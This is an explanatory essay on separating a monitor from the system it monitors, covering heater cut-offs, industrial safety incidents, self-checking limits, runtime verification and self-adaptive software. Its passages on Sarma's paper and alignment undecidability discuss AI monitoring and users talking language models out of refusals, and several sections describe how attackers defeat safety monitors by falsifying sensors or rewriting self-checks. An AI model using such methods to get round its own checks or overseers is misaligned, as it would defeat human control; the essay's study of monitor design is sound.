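# Self-reference and the separation of a monitor from the system it monitors

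## Controllers, monitors and the ways a monitor can be part of the system

In control engineering and computing, a monitor is a component that observes another component and checks whether its behaviour is acceptable. The observed component is usually a controller, which chooses the actions that steer a physical process or a program. Examples of controllers include a thermostat that switches a boiler and a script that adds servers when a website gets busy. If the controller goes wrong, the monitor raises an alarm or intervenes. The monitored system is everything the monitor must check, including the controller and the software and hardware the controller runs on.

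A designer has to decide how far a monitor may be part of the system it monitors. Putting the monitor inside the controller's own computer is cheap and gives it easy access to what the controller is doing. But the monitor then checks a system that includes itself, which is a kind of self-reference, and one fault or attack can disable both the monitor and the controller. Engineers in process plants, aviation and computer security keep monitors separate from what they monitor, to very different degrees. Designers of software that reconfigures itself face the same choice, since monitoring is one step of their standard design, the MAPE-K loop (monitor, analyse, plan and execute, with shared knowledge).

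### A heated tank

A hot-water tank illustrates most of the problem. A probe measures the water's temperature. The controller, a small computer, compares the reading with a set point of 60°C, closes a switch to the heater when the water is too cold and opens it when the water is warm enough. The monitor is an over-temperature cut-off that disconnects the heater's supply at 90°C and keeps it off until a person resets the cut-off.

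Until 2004, according to the trade magazine Building, British electric immersion heaters came with a thermostat but no separate cut-off. The plumbing served as the back-up, because an overheating tank would warm the cold-water cistern until the occupant noticed. A safety alert from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, *Scalding risk from domestic hot water systems* (2008), describes two fatal incidents within four years in which near-boiling water came through a bedroom ceiling onto people asleep below. The plastic cisterns gave way mainly because their bases were not fully supported, but the alert still recommends a cut-off independent of the thermostat. Since April 2004 the main manufacturers have built one into new heaters, set to operate at 98°C.

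### Faults, errors, failures and attacks

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides the standard vocabulary for what can go wrong. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the known or presumed cause of an error. A fault is dormant until it produces an error, at which point it becomes active.

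Suppose the tank's controller has a programming mistake that makes it substitute 20°C whenever the probe's signal disappears. This mistake is a fault, and it can lie dormant for years. If a wire then works loose, the controller holds a false temperature in memory, which is the error, and keeps the heater on. When the water passes 60°C and keeps getting hotter, the controller has failed, but the tank as a whole has not failed, provided the cut-off opens at 90°C.

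The cut-off can also fail, and Avižienis and colleagues give two ways any detecting mechanism can do so. It can signal a failure that has not happened, or give no signal when one has. Users immediately notice a cut-off that trips at 50°C, because the water never gets hot, but one that cannot trip looks the same as a working one until the controller fails.

This scheme also counts attacks as malicious faults, which someone introduces to do harm. An attack usually needs a vulnerability, an internal fault that lets an external one in. From inside the system, an attack can look like any other breakdown. On 29 December 2025, a Polish heat and power plant lost its steam turbine and its water treatment system. Maintenance was under way, and the plant first attributed the stoppage to a contractor's mistake. CERT Polska, the national incident response team, later established that an intruder had explored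 the network for a week, then stopped the plant's controllers and locked them with a password (*Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, 2026).

A cut-off adds protection because it and the controller will rarely be broken at the same moment if they have nothing in common. A shared part weakens this protection, because its breakdown produces a common-cause failure, the failure of two or more components from one shared cause. A designer worried only about accidents might reasonably accept a shared part that is very reliable. This reasoning does not work against an attacker who wants the water to boil, because the attacker will look for the weakest part on which both the controller and the cut-off depend and break it deliberately, however rarely it breaks by itself.

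### Six things a cut-off can share with its controller

The table lists six ways in which the tank's cut-off can be part of the system it monitors. In every row, the heater stays on and the cut-off does nothing.

| What the two share | A fault that disables both | An attack that disables both |
|---|---|---|
| Program and memory | The program hangs in a loop with the heater on, and never reaches the temperature check | An intruder installs altered firmware that heats without limit and leaves out the check |
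| Hardware and power | The supply voltage sags and the one processor freezes with its heater output on | Someone disturbs the supply deliberately until the processor freezes in that state |
| Access rights | A technician loads another tank's settings into both devices, with a set point and a limit far too high | An intruder with one stolen password raises the set point and the limit |
| Sensors | The only probe slips out of the water and reads room temperature | Someone feeds a false low reading into the probe's circuit |
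| Design origin | Both devices contain the same wrong formula, which turns 100°C into 50°C | An attacker finds a flaw in a software library that both devices use, and exploits it in each |
| Path to the heater switch | The contacts of the only relay weld shut | A saboteur wires a bypass around the only relay |

In cheap equipment, the controller and monitor commonly share a program. Many 3D printers, for example, keep the thermal protection for their heaters in the same firmware that runs the print. That protection becomes questionable once someone has compromised the firmware, according to Fabbaloo's *Firewall3D Watches Printer Hardware for Firmware Tampering*. Firewall3D is a research prototype that monitors the printer's electrical and thermal activity from outside and can halt the print.

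In hardware, a second probe can give a false sense of security. The heater manufacturer Watlow notes that the control probe and the safety probe often plug into the same heater controller, which can break. Units with an agency's safety certificate probably contain two independent microcontrollers, one for each probe. A shared power supply is dangerous when the electronics stop working but the heater still has current, as in the table. A blackout that takes out the controller, the cut-off and the heater together is harmless, since the water just cools.

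Access rights are easy to miss because they do not appear on a wiring diagram. According to Fluke's *7008 Users Guide*, the cut-off on the Fluke 7008, a heated laboratory bath, protects against software and hardware faults, a shorted heater switch and user error. But the operator sets the cut-off's limit from the controller's front panel, so anyone who can mis-set the temperature there can also mis-set the limit. The cut-off therefore protects only partly against user error.

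Two attacks on industrial sites show the harm this kind of sharing can do. On the day of the Polish heat plant's outage, the same attacker struck at least 30 wind and solar farms. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) describes how factory-set passwords let the intruder wreck the farms' remote controllers and, in two cases, their protection relays, the separate devices that detect and isolate electrical faults. Operator computers with a different administrator password survived. In 2017, attackers moved through the networks of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East to reach the dedicated safety system that shuts the plant down in an emergency. They installed malware that gave them complete remote control of that system, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). Bugs in the malware caused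 an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant went into a safe state. The FBI advises operators to keep safety systems on isolated networks and never to connect the workstations that program them to anything else.

A shared sensor contributed to the explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank there was filling with petrol when its level gauge stuck. An analysis by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows that the alarms took their signal from the same gauge, so they were useless too. The tank also had an independent high-level switch to stop the filling, but the COMAH Competent Authority's official report, *Buncefield*, records that it was inoperable. This fault was unrelated to the gauge. According to the Institution of Chemical Engineers, nobody had locked the switch's test arm in the operating position.

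An experiment on an infant incubator separates the effects of shared and unshared sensors more cleanly. In *Trick or Heat?*, Tu, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) used radio interference to falsify the reading from the incubator's skin temperature sensor, so that the machine heated a cabin that was already warm. One alarm compared the same false reading with the preset temperature, and it stayed silent as long as the researchers kept the two within 1°C of each other. A second alarm had its own air temperature sensor, and the researchers could heat the cabin to 38.5°C, but no higher, without setting it off. That temperature is still dangerous for a newborn. The incubator had no alarm for a cold cabin, and the researchers lowered the temperature to 29°C.

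Design origin is the hardest of the six to inspect, because two devices can share a design mistake even if they share no wiring. The 61508 Association, an industry group for functional safety, notes in its guide *Integrated and Separate?* (2017) that fully separate control and safety systems are likely to come from different vendors and design teams. This gives buyers some protection by default. When one vendor supplies both systems, the vendor has to build in differences deliberately, and the customer has to check that the same person does not engineer and maintain both.

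A second switch in series protects against a failure in the path to the heater. *Safety Temperature Limiters*, by the instrument maker JUMO, describes a furnace that a controller holds at 650°C. Above 700°C, a limiter with its own probe opens a second contact, which stops the heating even if the controller's contact has stuck closed. Tempco, which makes heaters for plating and cleaning tanks, uses a thermal fuse that can be wired into the heater circuit to cut the power directly.

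People share parts between a controller and its monitor mostly to save money. Emerson, which supplies both control and safety systems, reports that many process plants share sensors and valves between the two, sometimes to save on devices, wiring and piping.

### Different parts and a different standard

Everything in the table except design origin concerns architectural separation, the degree to which the monitor and the controller consist of different parts. The 61508 Association describes four arrangements for plants that have a control system and a safety system. In an air-gapped plant, the two have separate processors, networks and workstations. An interfaced plant adds a simple data link between them. An integrated plant puts both on a common network, sometimes with one engineering workstation. In a common architecture, the same logic unit runs both functions. Even a household cut-off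 can be hard to place on this scale. HSE's simplest suggestion for many homes is a "dual rod" thermostat, in which the independent cut-off sits inside the thermostat unit.

A monitor is conceptually separate from the controller if it applies its own statement of what must not happen and does not rely on the controller's description of itself. For the tank, the statement might be that the water must never exceed 95°C. This refers to neither the set point nor the purpose of the controller's program.

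Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, put this in mathematical form. A safety constraint is an inequality on the state of the physical system, such as 95 − *T* ≥ 0 for a water temperature *T*. Some states satisfy the constraint but lead inevitably to a violation. A hot heating element keeps giving off heat after the switch opens. If that heat can warm the water by another 5 degrees, a tank at 93°C with the element at full heat satisfies the constraint but will exceed 95°C even if the heater is switched off immediately. The safe states are those from which the available action, here switching off, keeps the constraint satisfied from then on. This cut-off therefore trips at 90°C rather than 95°C.

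Because the constraint does not depend on how the controller works, engineers can replace the controller without verifying the safety mechanism again. The controller can even be a person. In May 2016 an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. Without any report from the pilot, the automatic ground collision system detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

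The idea has roots in computer security, where a reference monitor checks every access to protected resources. In *Kernels for Safety?*, Rushby (1989) asked whether a similarly small component could ensure safety, and concluded that it can rigorously guarantee the absence of certain faults of commission (wrong actions). In the tank example, such a component could guarantee that no command turns the heater on above 90°C. The controller would still have to keep the water warm.

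Either kind of separation can exist without the other. A cut-off might have its own box, probe, processor, power supply and relay, but read the set point from the controller and trip 30 degrees above it, to avoid needless trips when someone changes the temperature. With the set point at 60°C, it trips at 90°C. If a memory fault in the controller then changes 60 to 160, the cut-off's limit rises to 190°C, which water in an open tank will never reach. The water boils even though all the cut-off's parts are separate and working. The incubator's preset-temperature alarm had some of the same weakness, since it checked for a departure from the controller's target and had no fixed limit.

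Suppose the box is removed and the controller's own program instead ends with a line that turns the heater off above 90°C, whatever the set point. This rule would have caught the corrupted set point, but it is useless if the processor freezes before reaching that line. A patent, *Control and method for operating an electric water heater*, describes a more careful version, whose control unit applies an adjustable operating threshold and a fixed temperature limit. *A Safety Kernel Architecture*, by Wika and Knight, develops the idea for larger systems. A small piece of software, the safety kernel, enforces safety policies independently of the application programs, so engineers can verify the kernel's properties without going through all the application code.

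A cut-off that shares a probe with the controller is only partly separate from it. If the cut-off reads the probe through its own circuit, it still forms its own reading. If it uses the temperature that the controller has calculated, it also inherits every mistake in that calculation. In one integrated design that Emerson describes, the safety system reads the sensor and passes the value to the controller, so a bug in the controller cannot alter the reading on which the safety system acts, although a broken sensor still gives both systems a wrong value.

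## What a system can and cannot establish about itself

A controller and its monitor share the most when they are one program that checks itself. Computer scientists call the study of such programs computational reflection. Smith (1982), in *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages Volume I*, showed how to build a system that reasons about its own inferences. Maes (1987), in *Concepts and Experiments in Computational Reflection*, gave what became the usual definition. A reflective program contains a model of itself and is causally connected to that model, so a change to either produces a matching change in the other.

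Maes compares this with a program that steers a robot arm and stores the arm's position. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes, and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. In a reflective program, the model describes the program itself. The tank's controller might store the interval between its probe readings. Changing that interval from one second to five slows the readings, and if something else slows the readings, the stored interval changes to match. Editing a comment in the source code that gives the interval would not change the readings, and the comment would not update if the readings slowed.

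Smith adds in *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* that the program needs a vantage point far enough from its own activity to examine it and close enough to see the details. This is awkward to arrange. For example, a debugger often uses the same stack (the memory that holds unfinished procedure calls) as the program it examines, so its programmers have to make it work around its own entries.

A system can observe much about itself from inside. Ordinary programs time their own tasks, log which rules they apply and watch for errors. Maes's *Computational reflection* describes a program that climbs a tree of categories looking for one with a given attribute. If a user accidentally makes the tree circular, the program keeps climbing until the stack overflows. A monitor inside the program catches the overflow and checks the tree for a circle. If it finds one, it stops the search. Otherwise the tree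 is just very large, so the monitor enlarges the stack and lets the search continue. Maes had to write the circle test as a plain loop because a test that kept calling itself, as the search does, would have overflowed the same stack.

A system's model of itself always leaves something out. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states, and a model that occupies only part of that memory has fewer, so it cannot represent every state of the whole. A program can hold a full copy of its own source code, but the code is only part of its state. Powell (2019), in *Artificial Consciousness and Security*, notes that in practice a program cannot read the current values of the registers (the processor's small working stores) it is using to read them, though it can archive old values and check them after a delay. Maes notes that some kernel of the system must also stay fixed, because a program can modify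 itself only so far and still run.

Within these limits, Maes describes the self-model as always accurate. But the interpreter, the software that runs the reflective program, has to keep the model and the program connected. If the interpreter is faulty, the model can be wrong, and the program has no other source to check it against.

Reflection also lets a program change itself. In *Reflecting on Self-Adaptive Software Systems*, Andersson, de Lemos and colleagues treat reflection as the foundation of self-adaptive software. They use "introspection" for inspecting the self-model and "intercession" for changing it. Maes warns that when a program repairs its own errors, its programmers may not know that anything went wrong.

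### The self-diagnosis argument

The case against trusting a system's verdict on itself has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some component of the system computes the verdict.
2. If the system has a fault, the fault may lie in that component.
3. A faulty component may return any verdict, including "all is well".
4. A broken system can therefore return the same "all is well" as a healthy one, which makes the verdict weak evidence of health.

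A passing self-check is weaker evidence that a system is sound when faults often lie in the component that computes the verdict. Suppose the tank's controller has 64 kilobytes of memory whose contents should never change, including 256 bytes that hold a checking routine and its reference total. Every hour the routine adds up all of this memory except the reference total, and compares the sum with that total. Flipping a single bit in the summed memory always changes the sum, so the routine catches any single flipped bit outside its own 256 bytes, and some inside them. But a flipped bit in the instruction that compares the two totals could make the routine report "all is well" whatever the sum.

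Assume the worst, that every flip inside the routine produces a false all-clear. If flips strike at random, 1 in 256 lands there. Suppose the chance of a flipped bit before the check is 1 in 1,000. After an "all is well", Bayes' rule gives

(0.001 × 1/256) ÷ (0.001 × 1/256 + 0.999) ≈ 1 in 256,000.

The all-clear lowers the odds of accidental corruption by a factor of 256, which is strong evidence even though it comes from the system being checked. But it provides no evidence against an attacker who raises the temperature limit and also rewrites the routine so that it always reports "all is well". If the chance of such an attack was 1 in 1,000 before the check, it is still 1 in 1,000 afterwards.

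A report of damage is more useful than an all-clear because the controller needs repair whether or not the report is correct. A correct report means the memory is damaged, and a false alarm means the routine that raised it is damaged.

Powell makes a similar distinction for operating systems, the programs that manage all the others on a computer. An operating system can detect that a program has crashed, ignores interrupts or takes too much memory, and can intervene. It can also detect attempts to modify its own functions, but in general it cannot detect attempts to modify the monitoring code attached to them. Powell's remedy is a separate hardware module that verifies the operating system.

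Self-checks are useful for finding faults outside the checking code. In a large program with a small check, most accidental faults are of this kind. Self-checks cannot show that the checking code itself, or the processor that runs it, works correctly.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A second argument against self-monitoring comes from mathematics and is easy to misapply. The halting problem is to find a procedure that always determines correctly, in finite time, whether any given program will eventually stop on any given input. Turing showed in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

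To prove this, suppose the procedure exists, and call it *H*. We can use *H* to build a program *D* that takes the text of a program *p* as input and runs *H* to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text. *D* then loops forever if *H* returns yes, and stops if *H* returns no. So when *D* is given its own text, it loops forever if *H* returns that it stops, and stops if *H* returns that it loops forever. *H* is wrong in both cases, so it cannot be the procedure we supposed.

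Rice's theorem (1953) extends the result from stopping to any property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has that property. Suppose there were such a procedure, and suppose that a program which loops forever on every input lacks the property. (If it has the property, the same reasoning works for the opposite property.) Let *g* be a program that has the property. To find out whether *p* stops on input *x*, we can write a new program that first runs *p* on *x*, discards the result and then behaves like *g*. The new program has the property if *p* stops, and lacks it if *p* does not, because it then loops forever on every input. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

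Neither proof depends on where the procedure runs. *H* could run on a bigger computer in another building, and *D*, which contains a copy of *H*, would still defeat it. Powell recommends self-monitoring for checking other processes, but not for finding out whether the monitoring process is itself in an endless loop, because that question is equivalent to the halting problem. It is, but a separate process can't answer the question in general either. Separation helps with hanging programs because the separate process keeps running. A watchdog, a timer that resets a system which fails to signal in time, waits for a fixed period and doesn't have to predict anything.

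Both theorems have appeared in recent arguments about AI. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes from Rice's theorem that no procedure can determine for an arbitrary AI model whether its outputs meet a given standard. It proposes building models whose architecture guarantees halting. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) replies that this makes it possible to check one fixed system, but not everything the system might turn itself into. It also argues that a second general AI cannot solve the problem by supervising the first, because the second would be equally impossible to certify. This supports the point that moving the monitor outside the system does not make the general question decidable.

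The theorems exclude only a procedure that always answers and is right about every program. Engineers can still prove that one particular program is safe, or refuse to run any program that lacks a proof. They can also check structural properties, such as whether a machine's description has at most 100 states. Gumbau Mezquita notes that Rice's theorem does not cover these properties. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it can reach. In practice there are too many, since even 64 kilobytes have 2⁵²⁴²⁸⁸ possible states. According to Gumbau Mezquita, the practical alternatives, including proofs attached to programs, sacrifice generality, speed or exactness. The tank's cut-off makes such a sacrifice when it shuts off the heater without determining whether the controller was about to do so.

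### What a monitor can judge from a finite run

A runtime monitor's task is easier than *H*'s because it only has to check whether the steps so far break a rule, not work out what a program would do on every input. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) gives such a monitor three verdicts: "true" if every possible continuation of the run satisfies the rule, "false" if every one violates it, and "unknown" otherwise.

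Consider three rules for the tank, assuming that it runs forever:

- *The water never exceeds 95°C.* A single reading of 96°C settles this as false. No finite run can settle it as true, because the water might still overheat tomorrow.
- *The water reaches 60°C at some point.* The first reading of 60°C settles this as true. No finite run can settle it as false.
- *Whenever the water cools below 50°C, it eventually gets back to 60°C.* No finite run can settle this either way. If the water is cold now, it may still warm up, and if it is warm, it may cool and stay cold.

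The rule about never exceeding 95°C is a safety property, which requires that nothing bad ever happens. The rule about reaching 60°C at some point is a co-safety property. Both are monitorable, meaning that whatever has happened so far, some continuation would produce a definite verdict. The rule about getting back to 60°C is not monitorable, but adding a one-hour deadline makes it monitorable because a monitor can detect a missed deadline.

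Some rules are worth monitoring in some cases but not in others. Suppose the owner chooses a mode at start-up. In summer mode the water must never exceed 95°C, and in winter mode it must always eventually get back to 60°C. The combined rule is not monitorable, because no verdict is possible once the owner chooses winter mode, but it is still worth monitoring in summer mode. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) discusses weak monitorability, a looser notion that researchers introduced for properties like this.

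Requiring a monitor to reach a definite verdict on every run is too strict. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) reports a result by Aceto and colleagues for programs that may stop at any point. For these programs, a monitor can always reach a correct verdict on only two properties, the one that every run satisfies and the one that no run satisfies. A program might stop before its first step, so the monitor must already have a verdict on the empty run. Verdicts are irrevocable and every run extends the empty one, so every run gets the same verdict.

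A monitor also provides information only about the run it observes. In *On the Monitorability of Session Types, in Theory and Practice*, Bartolo Burlò, Francalanza and Scalas (2021) studied monitors for communication protocols, such as a rule that a client must log in before requesting data. They proved that a monitor which observes only a program's messages cannot be both sound, meaning it flags only programs that break the protocol, and complete, meaning it can flag all such programs, because a faulty branch that the program never takes produces no messages to observe.

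### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Detecting a violation is often too late, so a monitor may also have to prevent one. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that observe each step a program is about to take and stop the program if the step would break the policy. These include firewalls, reference monitors and most enforcement mechanisms in operating systems. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are properties whose violations each happen at a definite step and cannot be undone by later steps. Formally, *P* is a safety property if, for every run σ outside *P*, there is a step *i* such that no continuation of the first *i* steps of σ belongs to *P*.

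The argument depends on the monitor's limits. The monitor has information about only the current run, so the policy must apply to each run separately. It has no information about the future, so it cannot allow a forbidden sequence of steps because later steps might make up for it. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps.

One of Schneider's example policies forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It switches to the second at the first file read, and after that it stops the program at any attempt to send. A monitor of this kind cannot enforce a ban on leaking secret information into a public value, because whether a leak has occurred depends on how that value would have differed in other runs. Nor can it enforce a rule that a paid-for service must eventually arrive. It can prevent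 a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver. Rushby's earlier conclusion about faults of commission was an informal version of Schneider's result.

However, a monitor cannot enforce every safety property. A rule that the water must get back to 60°C within an hour is a safety property, but the cut-off cannot prevent a violation, because it cannot stop the clock. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, divides actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login, but it cannot enforce delivery within three time units of a request, because it can only observe time passing. Using this distinction, the paper gives conditions for enforceability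 that are sufficient as well as necessary.

Monitors with more powers can enforce more properties. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* describes monitors that insert actions on a program's behalf and suppress dangerous ones. It also reports an earlier finding that monitors with access to a program's source text can enforce strictly more properties than analysis of the program before it runs can.

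Schneider assumes that the monitor receives correct and complete information about the program's steps, and that the program cannot alter the monitor's state or rules. The theorem therefore depends on isolation that a self-checking program lacks.

### Whether an optimiser can suspend itself

*Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026) combines the self-diagnosis argument with a claim about optimisation. The paper is mainly about large language models trained with human feedback. In this training, people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to turn such rankings into a single numerical reward, and further training adjusts the first model to earn more reward. Sarma claims that a system made entirely of optimisation loops can never reliably suspend itself when it is about to cross a line.

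Any finite system sometimes malfunctions, so Sarma argues that it needs a monitor that can halt it. If the monitor uses reasoning to decide when to halt, it relies on the same capacity that may be malfunctioning. Checking the monitor would take another monitor, and so on without end. A pure optimiser, Sarma argues, can only estimate its own probability of failure and weigh it against everything else. The system instead needs a built-in interrupt that halts the process directly when a boundary is crossed, without comparing rewards. Sarma compares this with a hand jerking back from a hot stove, and with a hardware watchdog. Unlike a watchdog, the interrupt would be an integral part of the system, though it would remain outside the reasoning it interrupts.

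Sarma's point about self-diagnosis is sound, but it has little to do with optimisation. A fixed rule stored in damaged memory is just as unreliable as an optimiser stored there, and an optimiser on separate hardware can monitor another one without sharing its faults. The case against optimisers in particular has to rest on Sarma's other point, that an optimiser will cross any boundary for enough reward. If accuracy contributes 100 points of reward and user satisfaction 10, Sarma says, the system will sacrifice accuracy whenever it can gain 101 points of satisfaction. But if satisfaction can never contribute more than 10 points, the trade is never worthwhile, and a perfect optimiser would respect the boundary whenever it could. Sarma objects that such a system is still only maximising. That may matter for whether it counts as an agent, which is the paper's main subject, but it doesn't affect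 whether the system stops at the boundary.

Real language models are not perfect optimisers, and users do talk them out of refusals. Sarma attributes this to manipulative prompts that make compliance score higher than refusal. However, the reward shapes a model during training, and the trained model does not normally use the reward when it answers. Sarma makes the same distinction when replying to the objection that humans are optimisers too, arguing that evolution selected for reproductive success but produced mechanisms that do not pursue it from moment to moment. A defender of language models could seemingly give the same reply. If so, testing is needed to establish how reliably a trained model stops.

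Sarma also considers the objection that developers could add an external filter to block forbidden outputs. Sarma replies that a filter manages the system from outside without giving it norms of its own, and that a finite list of rules cannot anticipate every situation. The limitation of finite lists is real, but Sarma otherwise concedes that an external component can stop an optimiser, which is what an engineer would want to know. For systems that combine an optimiser with other components, Sarma accepts that whether one of those components amounts to a true interrupt is an empirical question about the design.

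If the built-in interrupt shares a processor or a power supply with the rest of the system, one fault can disable both, however well the design protects the interrupt from the reward. The interrupt also has to recognise when to act. A watchdog can detect a missing signal without reasoning, but it will not react to a controller that boils the water while signalling on time. Sarma wants the interrupt to react to problems such as a medical claim without enough evidence, so some component has to assess the evidence, and that component may be faulty.

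## Managed and managing parts of self-adaptive software

Designers of self-adaptive software, which adjusts itself while it runs, start by dividing the system in two. Weyns (2020), in *An Introduction to Self-Adaptive Systems*, defines such a system by two principles. The first is that an outside observer sees it handle changes in its environment, its goals and itself with little or no human help. The second is that its engineer sees two distinct parts, a managed system that does the work users want and a managing system, which is a feedback loop that observes and changes the managed system. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*, gives the example of a sensor network in which the managed system collects data and the managing system minimizes the energy this takes.

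In running software, the managed and managing parts can share a program, a computer and every measurement, even though they look as separate on a diagram as the tank's controller and its cut-off.

### One adaptation of a server cluster

One of Weyns's exercises concerns Znn.com, a news site that serves stories from a pool of servers. Readers expect quick responses, the owner has a budget, and a big story sometimes brings more readers than the site can handle. The site can then serve reduced content, add servers or give paying customers priority.

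Suppose each server can handle 100 requests a second with full pages, or 150 with text-only pages. The site must respond within 2 seconds on average and use at most five servers. Within those limits, it should serve full pages if it can, and use as few servers as possible. Three servers are running when a story breaks and traffic rises from 240 requests a second to 540. One pass through the MAPE-K loop goes like this:

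1. The monitor step collects measurements from probes, small pieces of measuring code on each server. It records in the shared knowledge that each server now receives 180 requests a second and that the average response takes 6 seconds.
2. The analyse step compares these figures with the goals. Since 6 seconds is over the limit, the site needs a change.
3. The plan step works through the options. Five servers with full pages can handle only 500 requests a second. Three servers with text-only pages can handle 450, and four can handle 600. The plan is therefore to add one server and switch to text-only pages.
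4. The execute step uses effectors, the code that makes changes. It starts a fourth server, waits until the server responds, adds it to the pool and switches all four to text-only pages.

On the next pass, each server receives 135 requests a second and responds fast enough, so the loop changes nothing. When interest in the story fades, the loop brings back full pages and shuts down the extra server.

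Carrying out a plan can itself cause trouble. Weyns notes that scaling a cloud system might mean stopping and restarting a container (a packaged program with its own isolated environment), which disturbs any work in progress. The classic precaution is to wait for a quiescent state, in which the part about to change has no ongoing activity.

In MAPE-K, "monitor" means only the step that collects data. In the wider sense, a monitor also judges whether behaviour is acceptable, so it corresponds to the monitor and analyse steps together with the goals. The plan and execute steps form a controller for the managed system.

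### From autonomic managers to reference models

The loop comes from IBM, where Kephart and Chess published *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* in 2003. Weyns, Iftikhar and colleagues write in *Claims and Supporting Evidence for Self-Adaptive Systems* that the aim was to reduce the cost of owning complex computer systems by making them manage themselves. An autonomic system would configure, optimise, heal and protect itself. *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems* (2025) dates MAPE-K itself to an IBM publication of 2005.

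*On Decentralized Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Malek and Andersson, 2010) compares IBM's design with Rainbow, a framework by Garlan and colleagues. In IBM's design, each resource, such as a server or a program, has an autonomic manager that runs the four steps. Rainbow has three layers. The system layer contains the application, with its probes and effectors. The architectural layer holds a model of the running system's components, the connections between them, their properties, and the constraints that define acceptable configurations. A translation layer converts between the two. Rainbow periodically checks the model against the constraints and starts an adaptation when one is violated. The application can run on many machines, but Rainbow controls adaptation centrally.

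Weyns, Malek and Andersson's reference model builds on computational reflection. The application forms the base level, a meta-level above it monitors and adapts it, and further levels can handle broader goals. But the meta-level's model of the application is less tightly connected to it than in Maes's reflective programs, where the interpreter keeps the two consistent. On the news site, probes and effectors have to keep them consistent over a network. The knowledge base might list three healthy servers for several seconds after one has crashed, or for much longer if the probe has failed.

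The managed and managing systems have different names in other work, according to *On the Challenges of Self-Adaptation in Systems of Systems* (Weyns and Andersson, 2013). The managed system is also called the system layer, the managed resources, the base-level subsystem or the target system. The managing system is also called the architecture layer, the autonomic manager, the reflective subsystem or the controller.

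### Internal and external adaptation

Software could adapt long before it had a managing system. Exceptions in programming languages transfer control to special code when something goes wrong, and many network protocols tolerate faults. Weyns calls these mechanisms internal and contrasts them with an external feedback loop that monitors and adapts the system.

On the news site, an internal mechanism might be a line in the page-serving code that sends the text-only version whenever a full page takes more than 2 seconds to build. This is quick and needs no probes. But the line has no access to data about the other servers, so it cannot be used to decide whether the site needs a fourth server or just a better division of the work. If the owner changed the limit to 3 seconds, the programmers would also have to find and change every such line.

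Researchers give several reasons for preferring the external form:

- It keeps the concerns of users apart from the concerns of adaptation. The site's programmers can redesign the pages without touching the scaling rules.
- It supports reuse. The owner could run a second site with the same loop and different goals.
- It makes complexity easier to manage. *Methodological Considerations* gives this reason along with the first two.
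- It makes changes to running software systematic. Weyns traces this argument to Oreizy and colleagues, who wanted an alternative to ad hoc patches.
- It can work on an architectural model, which earlier researchers, as Weyns, Malek and Andersson report, considered the right level of abstraction and generality.
- It lends itself to analysis. Weyns and Andersson describe a traffic-monitoring system whose designers used model checking, an exhaustive search through the states of a model, to verify that the system would withstand certain faults.

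All six reasons concern modularity, reuse or analysis, and would still hold if both parts ran in one process on one computer. None requires the managing system to keep working when the managed system breaks down or an attacker takes it over.

Independence matters more in research on self-protecting software, which detects and counters attacks while it runs. Yuan and Malek, in *A Taxonomy and Survey of Self-Protecting Software Systems*, found that most designs that protect a whole system rely on a central controller. This makes coordination easier, but the controller can become a single point of failure, exposed to subversion and to denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a machine with requests. Some designers therefore put the controller on hardened, trusted hardware and software, or in its own network zone. The external form doesn't require these measures, and a designer who wants only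 reuse has no reason to add them.

The evidence for the benefits of self-adaptation used to be thin. Weyns and colleagues reviewed 96 papers, mostly from the field's SEAMS symposium between 2006 and 2011. About half supported their claims with simple examples and the rest with discussion, and none had industrial evidence. The papers reported almost no harm to software quality other than slower performance, and two-thirds reported no limitations.

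### Two parts on paper

The same review defines a self-adaptive system as one with a managed and a managing system, and adds that their software may be interwoven. Designers strictly separated the two parts in 70% of the 96 papers and mixed them in the rest. Some mixed them because the adaptation reached deep into the application, others because the system consisted of self-organising agents with no natural place for a manager.

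A system can therefore meet the definition with little architectural separation. It may still have some conceptual separation, because the managing system has its own goals. For example, the goal of responding within 2 seconds does not depend on how the page-serving code works, even if the lines that check it are scattered through that code.

Strict separation in this sense concerns how designers divide the software, not where each part runs. Weyns's conceptual model deliberately leaves out deployment, the assignment of software to machines, so a diagram with separate boxes for the two parts could describe software running in two data centres or on one laptop. *A MAPE-K-Based Method for Architectural Conformance Checking in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2024) proposes a way to check whether a system's architecture conforms to the MAPE-K model. Such a check could reveal an analyse step hidden inside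 the application, but not a shared power supply, because MAPE-K does not include power supplies.

### Probes, effectors and false measurements

Even when a managing system runs on its own machine, its probes and effectors must be inside the managed system, where the measurements and changes take place. If the operating system on one of the news servers freezes, the probe stops reporting and the effector stops carrying out commands. An intruder who controls the server can make the probe send false reports, and the managing system will act on them even if its own program is correct.

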